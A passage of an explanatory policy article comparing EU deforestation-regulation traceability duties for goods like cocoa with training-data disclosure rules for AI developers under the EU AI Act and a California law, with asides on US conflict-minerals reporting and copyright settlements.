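| Unit of disclosure | A quantity of goods, with every plot it came from | A model or group of models | An AI system or service |
| Who must keep records | The first company to put the goods on the EU market; later companies keep names of suppliers and customers | The model's provider | The developer must publish a summary, with no separate duty to keep records |
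| What passes between firms | The statement's reference number, to the first buyer | Technical information, including where data came from, to companies that build on the model | Nothing |
| Who verifies | National authorities, which check a share of companies each year | The AI Office, without checking individual works | Nobody routinely; the state can sue |
| Penalty | Maximum fine of at least 4% of EU turnover, confiscation, temporary bans | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably up to $2,500 per violation |
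| Does unknown origin bar sale? | Yes | No | No |

Going by the last row, commodity law seems stricter about unknown origins than data law. A trader who doesn't know where cocoa was grown will be unable to sell it on the European market, while a developer that doesn't know who wrote the web pages in its training data can still release the model with a general summary of them.

The comparison of the two EU laws is fair, but most commodity laws are less strict than the deforestation regulation. EU food law lets a bakery sell bread without knowing which farms grew the wheat. The US Food Traceability Rule is stricter, but no firm has to follow it yet.

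An American law on minerals, passed by Congress in 2010, is closer to the data laws. It requires listed companies to report on whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold may have financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first reports covered 2013 and were due in 2014. Under the original rules, companies could report for the first two years that they had been unable to determine this, and they could go on selling their products. The law also faced the same constitutional objection as California's. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government could not make companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", but it left most of the reporting duties in place.

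As of early December 2026, the deforestation regulation had not stopped any shipments, because no company had to comply with it yet. The two data laws were already in force. If the EU enforces the regulation weakly, importers may face lighter consequences for not knowing where their goods came from than its text suggests.

Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires a developer to keep technical documentation that describes the type and origin of its training data and how it obtained and selected the data. The developer must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, and some of the same information to companies that build on its model. Many open models are exempt. The documentation might answer some of Orr's questions, though the public won't see it. But a developer could write that it doesn't know who created much of the data, and that alone would not prevent it from selling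 the model.

A developer can still pay heavily for using the wrong data, as Anthropic did in its $1.5 billion settlement. But copyright law penalises using a work without permission, not failing to keep a record, and the owner first has to discover the use. Under the deforestation regulation, the importer has to show where the beans came from even if no one has accused it of wrongdoing.

The two EU laws also differ in who sees the information. Cocoa companies say their lists of farms are confidential, and xAI says the same of its datasets. The deforestation regulation can still require exact coordinates because importers send them to the authorities and don't have to publish them. The training summary is public, so the Commission left out much of what developers consider secret.
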